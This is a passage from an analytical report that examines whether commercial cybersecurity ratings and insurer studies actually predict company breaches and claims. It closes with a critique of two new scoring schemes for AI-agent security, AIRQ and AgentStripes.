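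The researchers then compared how organisations ranked on infections with how they ranked on each outside measurement, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). File sharing over BitTorrent, which people often use to share pirated films and software, had a correlation of 0.73 with infections. The other correlations were much weaker, at about 0.17 for both encryption errors and certificate errors, and 0.14 for the share of risky services open to the internet. With so many organisations, even these small correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in rank.

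Edwards and colleagues also calculate that organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't, other things being equal. The number comes from a regression, fitted to organisations with at least some infections, whose relevant part is:

log(b) = −5.763 × t₀ + 0.841 × t̂ + …

Here b is infections per employee, t₀ is 1 for an organisation with no file sharing and 0 for any other, and t̂ is the logarithm of the number of files shared per employee (or 0 if there are none). An organisation that shares exactly one file per employee has a t̂ of 0, so the equation puts its b at e^5.763, or about 318, times that of an organisation with no file sharing. But nine in ten of the organisations that share any files share fewer than 0.02 per employee. At 0.02 the equation gives a ratio of about 12, which is still a large effect, and the ratio is smaller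 at lower levels of sharing.

Some results were the opposite of what you would expect. Organisations with no infections had slightly more encryption errors than those with some. In real estate, a higher share of risky services was associated with fewer infections, though the evidence for that was weaker. In separate regressions for each industry, file sharing was the only measurement that mattered in every industry, and most of the others mattered in only a few. A rating firm that applies the same weights to every industry will probably misjudge some.

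The study's larger limitation is that it averaged all the measurements over the same year as the infections, so it shows an association but not that the measurements predict infections. Bitsight's rating also includes both file sharing and infections, so a link between them is weaker evidence that the rating predicts breaches than a fall in the rating before a breach would be. The study also examined a small set of actual data breaches and found file sharing and infections more common among the victims, but it describes this work as preliminary.

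### Bitsight's ratings and hospital breaches

In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, Choi and Johnson (2021) tested a finished commercial rating against a much better record of incidents. US law requires hospitals to report any breach of health information that affects more than 500 people, and the US health department publishes the reports. Smaller breaches are missing from this record.

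Hospitals that suffer breaches differ from other hospitals in ways that have little to do with security. In the data used in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, breached hospitals had 349 beds on average, compared with 225 for the others. Teaching hospitals made up 61 per cent of the breached group and 7 per cent of the rest.

Choi and Johnson dealt with this by propensity-score matching. They estimated each hospital's chance of being in the breached group from its ownership, teaching status, beds, revenue, expenses and the year, then matched each breached hospital with unbreached ones that had nearly the same estimated chance. The resulting sample had 257 breached and 331 comparison hospitals, with six years of data on each, or 3,528 hospital-years. To prevent Bitsight's penalty for a disclosed breach from creating the result, they used ratings from a month earlier, and for the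 month of a breach and the year after it they substituted the rating from the month before the breach.

Each additional rating point was associated with 0.6 per cent lower odds of a breach. Over 100 points this compounds to about 45 per cent lower odds, which would be useful to know about a supplier.

The matched hospitals probably contributed less to the 0.6 per cent figure than their number suggests. Choi and Johnson used a conditional logistic regression with hospital fixed effects, which compares each hospital with itself in other years. A standard regression of this kind drops any hospital that never had a breach, because such a hospital has no breach years to compare with its other years. The figure therefore means roughly that hospitals had lower ratings than usual in the years when they suffered a breach. This controls strongly for size and type, which rarely change, but it doesn't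 directly show a buyer which of two hospitals is safer.

The study also converted the odds into yearly probabilities, but these are very imprecise. At a rating of 300, the estimated chance of a breach is 49.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 21.5 to 77.2. At 400 it is 38.3 per cent, with an interval from 2.5 to 74.1. From 450 upward the interval includes zero. The average hospital in the study had a rating of 630, so the estimates are clearly above zero only at scores that few hospitals have. A rating of 700 may still mean a lower risk than one of 550, but the data are too thin to give a useful estimate for either.

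These figures are also not a real hospital's chances of being breached, because the sample was designed to include a high proportion of breached hospitals. Choi and Johnson drew it from roughly 4,800 hospitals, which had 257 breaches in six years, or about 0.9 per cent a year. An insurer who based a premium on the chart's 49.4 per cent would greatly overestimate the risk.

In the advance copy of August 2021, the paper's abstract gives the yearly breach probability for low-rated hospitals as 14 to 33 per cent, but the body gives it as 38.3 to 49.4 per cent. Burton uses the higher range in a post on Bitsight's website, *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*. Burton calls the study independent, and Bitsight didn't fund it, but Johnson advised the firm in its early days and holds options in it.

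Many hospital breaches come from lost equipment, theft or staff who disclose records without permission, none of which a scanner can observe. Choi and Johnson suggest that this is why the overall rating, which covers some human behaviour, was more strongly linked to breaches than Bitsight's separate score for infected machines. If so, the rating partly reflected how careful a hospital was in general.

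### What a rating adds to size and industry

The test by Hu and colleagues is probably the most informative for a buyer, because it measures how much a rating adds to facts that anyone can look up. They trained their first model only on each company's industry and number of employees. The second model also used Bitsight's ratings of the company, and the third added facts about its digital suppliers and their suppliers. They tested each model on companies that were not in its training data.

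The studies measured how well their models predicted breaches using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen company with a breach than to a randomly chosen company without one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

| Information in the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Industry and number of employees | 76.5% | 76.1–76.8% |
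| The same, plus Bitsight's ratings | 77.8% | 77.3–78.2% |
| The same, plus data on suppliers | 78.8% | 78.4–79.3% |

The basic model ranks about 765 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly, and adding the ratings raises that to about 778. The improvement is statistically significant but small. Among the companies that the models ranked as most at risk, the ratings brought no noticeable gain over industry and size.

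The basic model may predict well partly because of reporting rules. Being a health-care company was among its most important predictors, and American health-care companies have to disclose breaches that a shop or an oil company might not disclose. This would make industry look more predictive of breaches than it is and leave less for the ratings to explain. Ratings may also do better where the basic model can't tell companies apart, as when a buyer must choose between two retailers of the same size. A single AUC for all 38,345 companies doesn't show whether they do.

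Ratings do contain information beyond company size, at least in the data Bitsight supplied for the study. But a buyer who knows a supplier's industry and headcount already has most of the predictive power that these models achieved.

### When raters disagree

For *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (2021), Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues invited ten rating companies to score their own university, the University at Albany, and four agreed.

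| Firm | Score | Share of maximum | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages are a poor basis for comparison. The study divides each score by the maximum possible score, although Bitsight's scale starts at 250. Measured from 250, the university's Bitsight score was 45 to 49 per cent. ComplyScore's 80 was only an initial mark, which the company would normally follow with a questionnaire. The other three firms all rated the university's security as weak, so they agree more than the percentages suggest.

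Bitsight, RiskRecon and ComplyScore agreed less about the reasons for their ratings of the university. Bitsight warned that botnet infections were highly likely and that attackers might already have exploited some devices. But RiskRecon gave the university a perfect 10 in the category that covers current compromises, and ComplyScore reported no infections in the past 12 months. A security manager at the university who received all three reports wouldn't know whether to look for infected machines.

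One university can't show how well raters agree in general, since that depends on whether they put many organisations in a similar order. Keskin and colleagues say as much and call for a larger sample. The answer matters because disagreement limits how well a score can predict. Suppose that a score X is the sum of an organisation's true security T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

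reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

If two raters measure the same T with independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their scores equals this reliability. The error has no connection with later incidents, so it can only weaken the correlation between the score and an outcome Y:

correlation of X with Y = correlation of T with Y × √reliability

If a score has a reliability of 0.6, its correlation with a perfectly recorded outcome can be at most √0.6, or about 0.77. It would reach that maximum only if true security completely determined the outcome, and luck and the attackers' choice of targets matter too. If true security had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the score's correlation with it would be about 0.23. Errors in the incident records lower the correlation further in the same way. If the records have a reliability of 0.5, the maximum falls to √(0.6 × 0.5),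 or about 0.55.

The formula applies to random error, but raters may also disagree because they measure different things. A firm that concentrates on websites and one that concentrates on infected machines could each be good at predicting one kind of attack, and a buyer might do best with both. Close agreement wouldn't be strong evidence that the scores measured security either, since two firms whose scores mostly reflected the size of the rated organization would also agree closely. Hanad and colleagues describe how earlier researchers avoided relying on a single noisy indicator. They estimated the security of providers by combining several abuse datasets with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a student's ability from answers to many questions.

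Recent independent work has studied related problems. Hanad and colleagues predict how a company's rating will change after it fixes a fault, which is useful to the company but doesn't predict breaches. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares systems that score individual software flaws. It measures how far the systems agree and, separately, how well each one identifies flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The paper warns that the catalogue is an imperfect guide because it omits flaws that attackers exploit before anyone else knows of them. The same two-part design would suit company ratings. Several rating firms would score the same few thousand companies on the same day, and researchers would compare the scores first with one another and then with the next year's breaches.

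## What rating firms and insurers found in breach and claims data

Insurance brokers have their clients' claims records, which academics rarely get. A company that wants its insurer to pay must report an incident, even one it could legally have kept quiet. Claims leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to claim for, but they are probably the best large record of incidents. Brokers and rating firms have used claims and public breach reports to test external ratings of company networks, though not of AI agents. In all the studies, companies with poor scores had more incidents overall. The studies are much less clear about how much of the difference comes from security and how much from company size, and the organisations that ran them usually had a commercial interest in the ratings or related services.

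### The rating firms test themselves

In 2015 Bitsight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches over two years, using breach records from the insurance consultancy Advisen. Fagan reports in *From the Server Room to the Board Room* that companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as companies rated 700 or above. This comparison leaves out companies rated between 400 and 700, a range that includes the average hospital in Choi and Johnson's study.

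Neither Fagan's post nor Bitsight's datasheet on the study states whether the ratings came before the breaches. The order matters because Bitsight lowers a company's rating after a breach. Verisk, an insurance data company, found a smaller gap in a separate analysis. According to Bitsight's summary of that analysis, the probability of a breach was below 1 per cent for companies rated 700 or more and nearly 3 per cent for those rated below 500.

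SecurityScorecard ran a more careful study, which Sohval (2024) describes in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*. The firm collected 16,583 disclosed breaches from January 2019 to June 2023, leaving out stolen laptops, employee theft and accidental disclosures. It then selected 16,583 organisations without a known breach, with the same mix of network sizes as the breached group.

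Organisations tend to discover a breach months after it happens, so a score from the day of discovery would describe the wrong period. SecurityScorecard instead takes the midpoint between the reported start and end of a breach and goes back 90 days, the median delay before discovery in a public database of incidents. It then averages the organisation's measurements from four weeks before that date to four weeks after. For a breach reported as lasting from 1 to 31 March, the window runs from mid-November to mid-January, before the reported start. But for one reported as lasting from January to December, the window runs from early March to the start of May, when the intruders had already been inside for at least two months, and the scan may pick up traces of the break-in. Sohval treats the calculated date as an estimate of when the breach occurred, so the study mostly measures organisations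 at about the time of the break-in and doesn't forecast it.

SecurityScorecard next calculated how strongly each of more than 200 types of measurement correlated with breaches, and reset the weights in its score accordingly. With the new weights, an organisation graded F was 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as one graded A. Sohval calls this a 79 per cent improvement, so the ratio with the old weights must have been about 7.7.

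The firm tested the new weights on the same four and a half years of data it had used to set them, and Sohval describes no separate set of breaches held back for testing. A score fitted to one set of breaches usually predicts the next set a little less well. The firm fitted about 200 weights to data on more than 33,000 organisations, so luck probably accounts for little of the improvement. The bigger danger is that attackers change their methods, and only a test on breaches after June 2023 could show whether the weights still work.

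The figure of 13.8 also depends on the proportion of breached organisations in the sample. SecurityScorecard calculates the share of organisations with each grade that had a breach, then divides it by the share for grade A. If 90 of 100 organisations graded F had a breach, and 10 of 100 graded A did, the ratio would be 9. If the sample had ten times as many organisations without a breach, the shares would be 90 of 190 for F and 10 of 910 for A, and the ratio would be about 43. Breaches are rare among a buyer's real suppliers, so 13.8 may even be too low for them. Sohval accepts that the actual risks will vary between portfolios.

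### Ratings against insurance claims

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) comes closer to a real forecast. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations, and the broker matched them to its own insurance clients without giving Bitsight access to the claims. The matched sample covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years. An incident meant a malicious attack that led to an insurance claim or notification between 2018 and 2021. The incident rate was 2.35 per cent, or roughly 370 incidents.

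Marsh McLennan took the ratings at the beginning of each year and counted incidents during that year, so no incident could lower the rating meant to predict it.

| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Incident rate compared with the top band |
|---|---:|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

The risk rises steeply as ratings fall below 650 but barely changes with ratings above 700. The study reports no adjustment for revenue or industry.

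Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its risk vectors had statistically significant correlations with incidents. Marsh McLennan used the rank-biserial correlation, which pairs every victim with every non-victim. It is the share of pairs in which the victim has the better score minus the share in which the victim has the worse score. Without ties, a value of −0.2 means the victim had the worse score in 60 per cent of pairs.

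Patching speed had the strongest correlation. Four of the rating's components, including patching speed, correlated more strongly than the overall rating because Bitsight had given them little weight. A buyer in 2022 would have done better to look at the patching grade than at the overall rating. Bitsight planned to use these results to revise its rating, but the same claims can't then serve as an independent test of the revised version.

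For single risk vectors, risk in the raw data sometimes fell as a grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and averaged neighbouring grades in its main table. Chance is a reasonable explanation with so few incidents spread over five grades, but the averaging hides how uncertain the change in risk is from one grade to the next.

Marsh McLennan ran a similar study with SecurityScorecard, on about 12,000 clients and incidents from 2019 to 2021. It defined incidents more broadly, including accidents and events that clients reported only because they might lead to a claim. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* reports that seven of the firm's component scores predicted incidents. The strongest predictor was endpoint security, which measures whether laptops and phones run outdated browsers and operating systems.

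Weak encryption settings had the highest correlation with public breaches in Sohval's study, but Marsh McLennan found only a weak relationship between its clients' incidents and Bitsight's encryption measures. Tuning a security rating to public breaches may therefore make it less useful to insurers.

### Gallagher Re's 62,000 companies

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon*, from 2024, is the largest of these claims studies. It covers more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries, 589 million internet addresses and over 1,000 claims above a set size. Bitsight supplied the scan data and, as in the Marsh McLennan study, never saw the claims. Gallagher Re used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it.

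The model sorted the companies into fifths by predicted risk. With scan data alone, the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth. When Gallagher Re added each company's industry, revenue, location and policy limit, the ratio rose to 6.93. The study doesn't give the ratio for company data alone, which an insurer would need to work out what the scan adds. It does report that models with both kinds of data rank companies better than models with only one.

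Scan data from other firms also did well in the combined models. The best predictor varied by type of claim. For ransomware, it was patching speed. For business email compromise, in which criminals misuse or imitate a company's email to steal money, the best predictors were the email records DKIM and SPF, which have very little weight in Bitsight's current rating. Gallagher Re is less confident in the email result because insurers often misclassify such claims.

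#### What a 16 per cent cut in the loss ratio is worth

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims costs divided by the premiums it earns. Gallagher Re estimates that removing the worst fifth of companies from its study portfolio would have cut the loss ratio by 16.35 per cent.

An insurer might earn €100 million in premiums and pay €60 million in claims, with the worst fifth of its customers paying a fifth of the premiums. If dropping those customers cuts its loss ratio by 16.35 per cent, from 60 per cent to about 50, it then earns €80 million in premiums and pays about €40 million in claims. The dropped customers had paid €20 million in premiums and cost about €20 million in claims, so the insurer still has about €40 million left. It has less work and ties up less capital, which is worth something, but the 16 per cent cut in its loss ratio is not extra profit. An insurer with a higher initial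 loss ratio would gain more, because the customers it dropped would have been losing it money.

#### Why the better 80 per cent look alike

Gallagher Re's model identified the worst companies but could hardly distinguish among the rest. Companies with excellent external security didn't have materially fewer claims than those with good security. Gallagher Re's earlier *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) found the same and offers a likely reason. Much ransomware starts with automated attacks that search the internet for a few common weaknesses, such as exposed remote log-in. A company without those weaknesses avoids most such attacks, so further improvements to its network help little.

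Email fraud depends more on human error, and the worst 60 per cent of companies had a raised risk of it. A scanner also can't detect staff training or internal controls, which may separate a good company from an excellent one.

If the better-scoring 80 per cent of companies all have the same risk and the worst-scoring fifth have 3.17 times as much, roughly 3.6 per cent of the worst fifth and 1.1 per cent of the others made a claim. This limits the score's usefulness, because more than half of all claims would still come from companies that the scan had rated as fine.

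#### Unseen companies, but not a later year

The 2023 study used scans from the start of each policy and claims from the period that followed. Gallagher Re trained the model on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, with no company in both parts, so the model could not score well by memorising individual companies. But both parts covered the same period, so the test results could partly reflect which weaknesses attackers favoured at that time. The 2024 study also reports results on unseen data, but does not state that the data came from a later period.

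The difference matters because the predictors change over time. Between the two studies, weak mobile apps became stronger predictors and exposed ports became weaker ones, perhaps because more people worked from home. In the 2023 study, botnet data did not improve the prediction once the model included the other measurements, although Bitsight's rating still gives signs of infection a lot of weight. Gallagher Re cautions that claims from 2016 and 2017, when criminals used botnets more, might have produced a different result.

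Both studies also found that a company's record over 12 months predicted claims better than its score on a single day, which supports the idea that ratings measure habits. But Gallagher Re describes the 12 months as a synthetic policy lifecycle and doesn't make clear whether that period ends before the policy begins. If it overlaps with the claims period, some low scores may have come after the incident.

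The 2024 study's appendix lists other weaknesses. Insurers often fail to record a customer's web address, so it is hard to match the customer to a scan. Claims are so rare that the model may find false patterns or miss real ones, especially for a single type of claim. The research has mainly covered how often companies claim, and much less how large their claims are. The appendix also reports that rating firms' scores for the same company vary widely. The 2023 study had charted this variation for five firms, and concluded that overall scores often gave most weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims.

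### Revenue, addresses and a hand-made map

Revenue was the best predictor of claims in both Gallagher Re studies. The second best in 2024 was the number of internet addresses, which the earlier model didn't include. A large company has more computers to attack, more employees to deceive and more money to extort. Gallagher Re's method of counting claims may also contribute, because a large company's losses are more likely to exceed a fixed minimum claim size.

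Marsh McLennan's study with SecurityScorecard shows how strong the effect is.

| Annual revenue | Companies | Incident rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under $100 million | 8,092 | 1.6% |
| $100–500 million | 3,062 | 7.0% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 559 | 9.3% |
| Over $1 billion | 955 | 9.9% |

(Together these rates imply an overall rate of 3.9 per cent, although the study gives 3.1.)

The largest companies by revenue had about six times the incident rate of the smallest, a bigger difference than the 4.8-fold gap between the bottom and top bands of Bitsight's rating. Anyone can look up a company's revenue. The evidence for the component scores was weaker within revenue bands. The best predictor changed from band to band, and the study found only statistical noise among companies with revenues between $500 million and $1 billion.

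Size is therefore a confounder because it affects both the score and the outcome. Rating firms adjust for it, but Gallagher Re still found that many security measures were highly correlated with revenue. Its figure of 3.17 for scan data alone also partly reflects size, since the study counts the number of addresses as scan data and ranks it first among the scan-based predictors.

An organization's revenue doesn't reliably indicate how many IP addresses it has. A consultancy can earn a lot with few servers, while a university may have a huge network and a modest income. Gallagher Re suggests that insurers look for companies with high revenue and few addresses, which may be safer than their size implies. Scans are useful for finding these companies, although an address count measures how much there is to attack, not how well the company defends it.

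The strangest predictor of claims was how Bitsight had mapped a company's network. Bitsight normally combines software with research by its staff, which it calls a curated approach, but it may use software alone when an insurer wants a quick assessment. Gallagher Re found that companies with a curated map were more likely to make a claim, in every revenue band. In its chart of Bitsight's risk factors, curation ranks first, ahead of patching speed.

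Curation can't make a company less secure. One possible explanation is that analysts find forgotten servers that software misses, so a curated company has a more complete record of its weaknesses. Another is that Bitsight curates the companies its customers ask about, which are probably better known and do business with more partners, and so attract more attackers. Another Gallagher Re chart, which adds revenue, address count and other company data, gives the second explanation some support. Curation drops to fifteenth of sixteen predictors there, so its earlier rank may have partly reflected company size and prominence. However, patching speed also drops, to thirteenth, and according to the appendix the model can divide importance among related factors, so the exact ranks are not very reliable.

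The data used to test a rating reflect the rating firm's business as well as the rated company's security. If a firm studies its important companies more closely, the amount of effort it spends on each one can predict incidents even if none of its findings do.

### Leaked passwords and other newer signals

In 2025 Gallagher Re repeated the analysis with data from Orpheus, a firm that rates cyber risk from the attacker's point of view. *Gallagher Re reveals leaked data as a strong predictor* (Mixides, 2025) reports that the study covered more than 47,000 companies and over 1,000 claims. Companies in the worst fifth by Orpheus's score were more than twice as likely to claim as those in the best fifth, and more than three times as likely to claim for ransomware.

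The new element was leaked information, such as passwords and financial records found online. *TIDE analysis* (Poynter, Motwani and Gildea) concludes that adding this information helps predict claims better than industry and revenue alone. This is plausible because a criminal with a working password doesn't need an unpatched server. But leaked passwords may also be left over from an earlier breach, and a company with more employees has more passwords that can leak. The data also contain false positives, which Orpheus tries to filter out.

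The study again found that network size mattered. *Leaked data found to be key signal in cyber claims analysis* (Araullo, 2025) reports that the number of a company's network addresses visible from outside can be more strongly related to claims than its revenue or headcount.

Marsh McLennan tested CyberCube's signals in 2024. According to CyberCube, the study covered about 3,700 policies held by 3,200 companies, and 5.37 per cent had a claim in 2022 or 2023. Phishing domains, web addresses that criminals can use to impersonate a company, were among the strongest signals. Criminals presumably prefer to impersonate well-known companies, so this signal may reflect how well known a company is as much as how at risk it is. The study tested each signal alone, so it couldn't separate the two.

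### Asking companies about their controls

Marsh McLennan has also tested inside evidence. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, from 2023, it compared American clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with a year of claims and notifications, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated a signal strength:

signal strength = incident rate among companies without the control ÷ incident rate among companies with it

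This is the relative risk under another name. A value above 1 means that companies with the control had fewer incidents.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
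| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan's press release led with the first row, reporting that companies with this control were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. But only 4 per cent of companies lacked the control. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 companies, that would be 40. If 2 per cent of the other 960 had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean only four or five incidents among the 40, and two fewer would almost halve the ratio.

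The two patching rows seem reversed, since critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones. A likely explanation is that companies aiming to fix even the less urgent flaws within a week are unusually well run.

Multi-factor authentication did badly, with a signal strength of 1.25 when companies required it for remote log-in, 0.85 for administrators and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Companies that required it in the last two cases had slightly more incidents. The figure was higher, at 1.44, for companies that required it in all three cases. Marsh McLennan infers that the control works only when companies apply it broadly. That may be right, but large companies are probably more likely both to require it and to suffer an attack, and the study did not adjust for size or for the other controls a company had.

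The 2025 edition, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, reports much smaller differences. Companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Covering each additional quarter of a company's computers with detection software was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach. If these differences compound, the likelihood would be about a third lower with full coverage than with none. Companies using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than those using the ordinary kind.

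These figures measure finer distinctions than the yes-or-no answers from 2023, so they don't prove that the controls have become less effective. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly every company now has multi-factor authentication, so having it no longer separates safer companies from riskier ones. Insurers helped make it this common by demanding it.

The 3.17 from Gallagher Re's scans is higher than the 2.23 for security software, but this isn't evidence that scans predict better than questionnaires, because the two figures compare different kinds of groups. The first compares the top and bottom fifths of a ranking, while the second compares everyone who answered yes with everyone who answered no. A fair comparison would use scans and questionnaires on the same companies, and none of these studies does.

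### Who ran the tests

The rating firms carried out their own studies. The brokers' reports don't state who paid for the analysis.

| Study | Who held the incident data | Was there a test on later incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan (Bitsight, 2015) | Bitsight, using Advisen's records | Not stated |
| Sohval (SecurityScorecard, 2024) | SecurityScorecard | None described |
| Marsh McLennan on Bitsight, 2022 | Marsh McLennan | Yes, ratings from the start of each year |
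| SecurityScorecard with Marsh McLennan, 2023 | Marsh McLennan | Not stated |
| Gallagher Re, 2023 | Gallagher Re | Claims came after the scans, but the model's test covered the same period as its training |
| Gallagher Re, 2024 | Gallagher Re | On unseen data, period not stated |
| Marsh McLennan questionnaire, 2023 | Marsh McLennan | None described |

Keeping the claims away from the rating firm is a safeguard because the firm can't adjust its scores to fit them, but the broker still isn't disinterested. SecurityScorecard (2022) announced a collaboration with Marsh McLennan a year before their joint study appeared, and five of the nine people on the study's project team worked for SecurityScorecard. Marsh McLennan also sells advice in this market, offering to help clients decide which outside cyber risk model to license (*Cyber data, analytics, and modelling center of excellence*). Its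 2022 paper on Bitsight is labelled an "academic paper" and recommends that companies use Bitsight's measures to prioritise their security work and negotiate insurance.

Gallagher Re argued in 2023 that a study independent of any rating firm would earn more trust than public reports produced through partnerships. A year later it described Bitsight as its partner, and a Bitsight vice president contributed to its report. Its commercial interest still differs slightly from a rating firm's, because it sells TIDE, a tool that turns raw scan data into predictions for insurers. It benefits if scan data are valuable but the rating firms' own scores are not good enough, which is roughly what it concluded in its studies.

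Bitsight has also overstated what others' research shows. *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, a post by Campanelli on the firm's website, presents the study by Edwards and colleagues as support for the ratings, but that study dealt mainly with botnet infections, and one of its authors had worked for Bitsight.

Results that hurt the publisher are more credible. Marsh McLennan reports, in a paper that Bitsight distributes, that the overall rating did worse than four of its components. Gallagher Re admits that its model can't rank most companies, and SecurityScorecard published the revenue band in which its scores predicted nothing. But readers can't know which results stayed private. Gallagher Re has tested several other rating firms' data against claims and published the results without naming the firms, so buyers can't tell which did badly.

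## What current scores for AI agents measure

Scores for AI agents are much newer than company ratings, and nobody appears to have compared any of them with later incidents. Some rate a finished product, while others rate a single release of source code, an add-on, a model under attack or a company's website. Most rely on public documents or laboratory tests instead of internet scans, so they only loosely resemble a Bitsight rating.

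### AIRQ: the product as shipped

The broadest of these scores is the AI Risk Quadrant, or AIRQ, from the security company Adversa AI and outside contributors. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) uses it to rate 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer-service bots. AIRQ rates a product in its documented default configuration, so a safeguard that customers have to switch on doesn't raise the score.

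An automated AI pipeline collects public evidence, such as suppliers' documentation, databases of known flaws and published research, and works out the scores. People then review whatever it flags and approve the final list. Each agent gets three scores:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10: how easily an attacker can reach and manipulate the agent.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10: how much damage a hijacked agent could do, for example by running code or using stored passwords.
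- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15: how well the product filters inputs and outputs, isolates the agent, restricts its actions and monitors it.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives the formula that combines them:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

Adversa AI treats a D of 7 as adequate. At that value the fraction equals 1, so the score is B. A larger attack surface lowers the score if defences are weaker than that and raises it if they are stronger.

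Higher scores are meant to be better, and Adversa AI suggests reading 6 or more as "minimal risk" and anything below 3 as "critical risk". But the formula multiplies by the blast radius, so an agent that could do more damage gets a better score. For example, if two invented agents both have an A of 5 and a D of 7, the one with a blast radius of 8 scores 8 (minimal risk) and the one with a blast radius of 2 scores 2 (critical risk). Even with full marks for defence, the less dangerous agent would score only about 3.1, which is still "high risk".

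Adversa AI deliberately marks down agents with little capability, even if they are well defended, because it wants the score to reflect how much capability a company can take on with matching defences. That may suit a buyer looking for a powerful agent, but it could give worse scores to agents that are likely to cause smaller losses. Suppose the shoe shop applied the formula to its own refund agent, then narrowed the agent's permissions, halving its blast radius from 6 to 3. With A and D still at 5 and 7, the score would drop from 6 to 3. Anyone who tests AIRQ against incidents should therefore test its three components separately.

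The defence score also depends on how much a supplier publishes. A control can earn the full 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, for example by reading the code. Technical documentation from the supplier earns at most 2 points, and an inference from the product's design at most 1. Neelou and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the defence credits they awarded had no public verification. Neelou explains in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) that independent verification here means evidence from public sources, not a supplier's confidential documents. The 83 per cent is therefore the share of credits that lacked public proof, and it is little guide to how many of the defences would fail.

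Attack surface has a different bias. A published flaw adds up to 2 points to the factor it concerns, so an agent that many researchers have studied can look worse than one that nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". A documented real-world incident also adds 2 points, so, as with Bitsight's penalty for breaches, only incidents after the scoring date can fairly test the score.

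Some of the headline findings compare one part of the scoring system with another, though they sound like predictions. For example, tool execution scores account for 76 per cent of the variation in blast radius scores. Both come from the same pipeline, and the ability to run code is itself a component of blast radius, so the figure isn't evidence about actual damage. Another finding is that 98 of the 100 agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. This combination is dangerous, but because nearly all the agents share it, it can't help much to predict which of them will have an incident.

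Neelou and colleagues also observe that confirmed incidents cluster in the supply chain (connectors, marketplaces and software packages), while most prompt-injection attacks on agents come from laboratory demonstrations. The factor for plugins and supply-chain integrity makes up only 8 per cent of the attack-surface score. The factor for external data, which is the main route for prompt injection but also includes marketplaces, makes up 14 per cent. Weights based on past incidents might well be different.

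### AgentStripes: one release of the code

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Three AI judges read a selection of the agent's code and documentation and score 40 capabilities from 0 to 3. These capabilities include stopping after a set number of steps and waiting for a person's approval before taking actions with real-world effects. Software then checks that the passages the judges quote appear in the files.

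The method combines each rating *r* with a credit *e* for the strength of the evidence. The credit is usually 0.5 for documentation and 0.7 for code, and rises to 1 for tests in the assessor's own environment. Each capability then contributes

(r ÷ 3) × e

to a weighted average. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation contributes 0.5, slightly more than an adequate one that the judges can see in the code, at 0.47. Naik and colleagues point out this quirk themselves, and they report the ratings and the strength of evidence separately as well.

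An agent that falls short of "adequate" on any of six safety capabilities, such as protecting secrets, can't get more than one stripe, even if its average is good. To get more than two, an agent must also demonstrate its safety behaviours in actual runs.

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public code repositories. They didn't run the agents, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got a range, either 0 to 1 or 1 to 2, because the judges hadn't seen a file they needed. The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the median agent folder held more than 130. Reporting a range was the right choice, because a single low score would have penalized the agent for files the judges hadn't seen.

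When a fresh panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of files changed as well, only 11 of 22 did, about as many as chance would produce. A score that unstable can have only a weak relationship with later incidents, even if its criteria are sensible. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing results, and the number of repositories with a headline level of zero went from none to nine.

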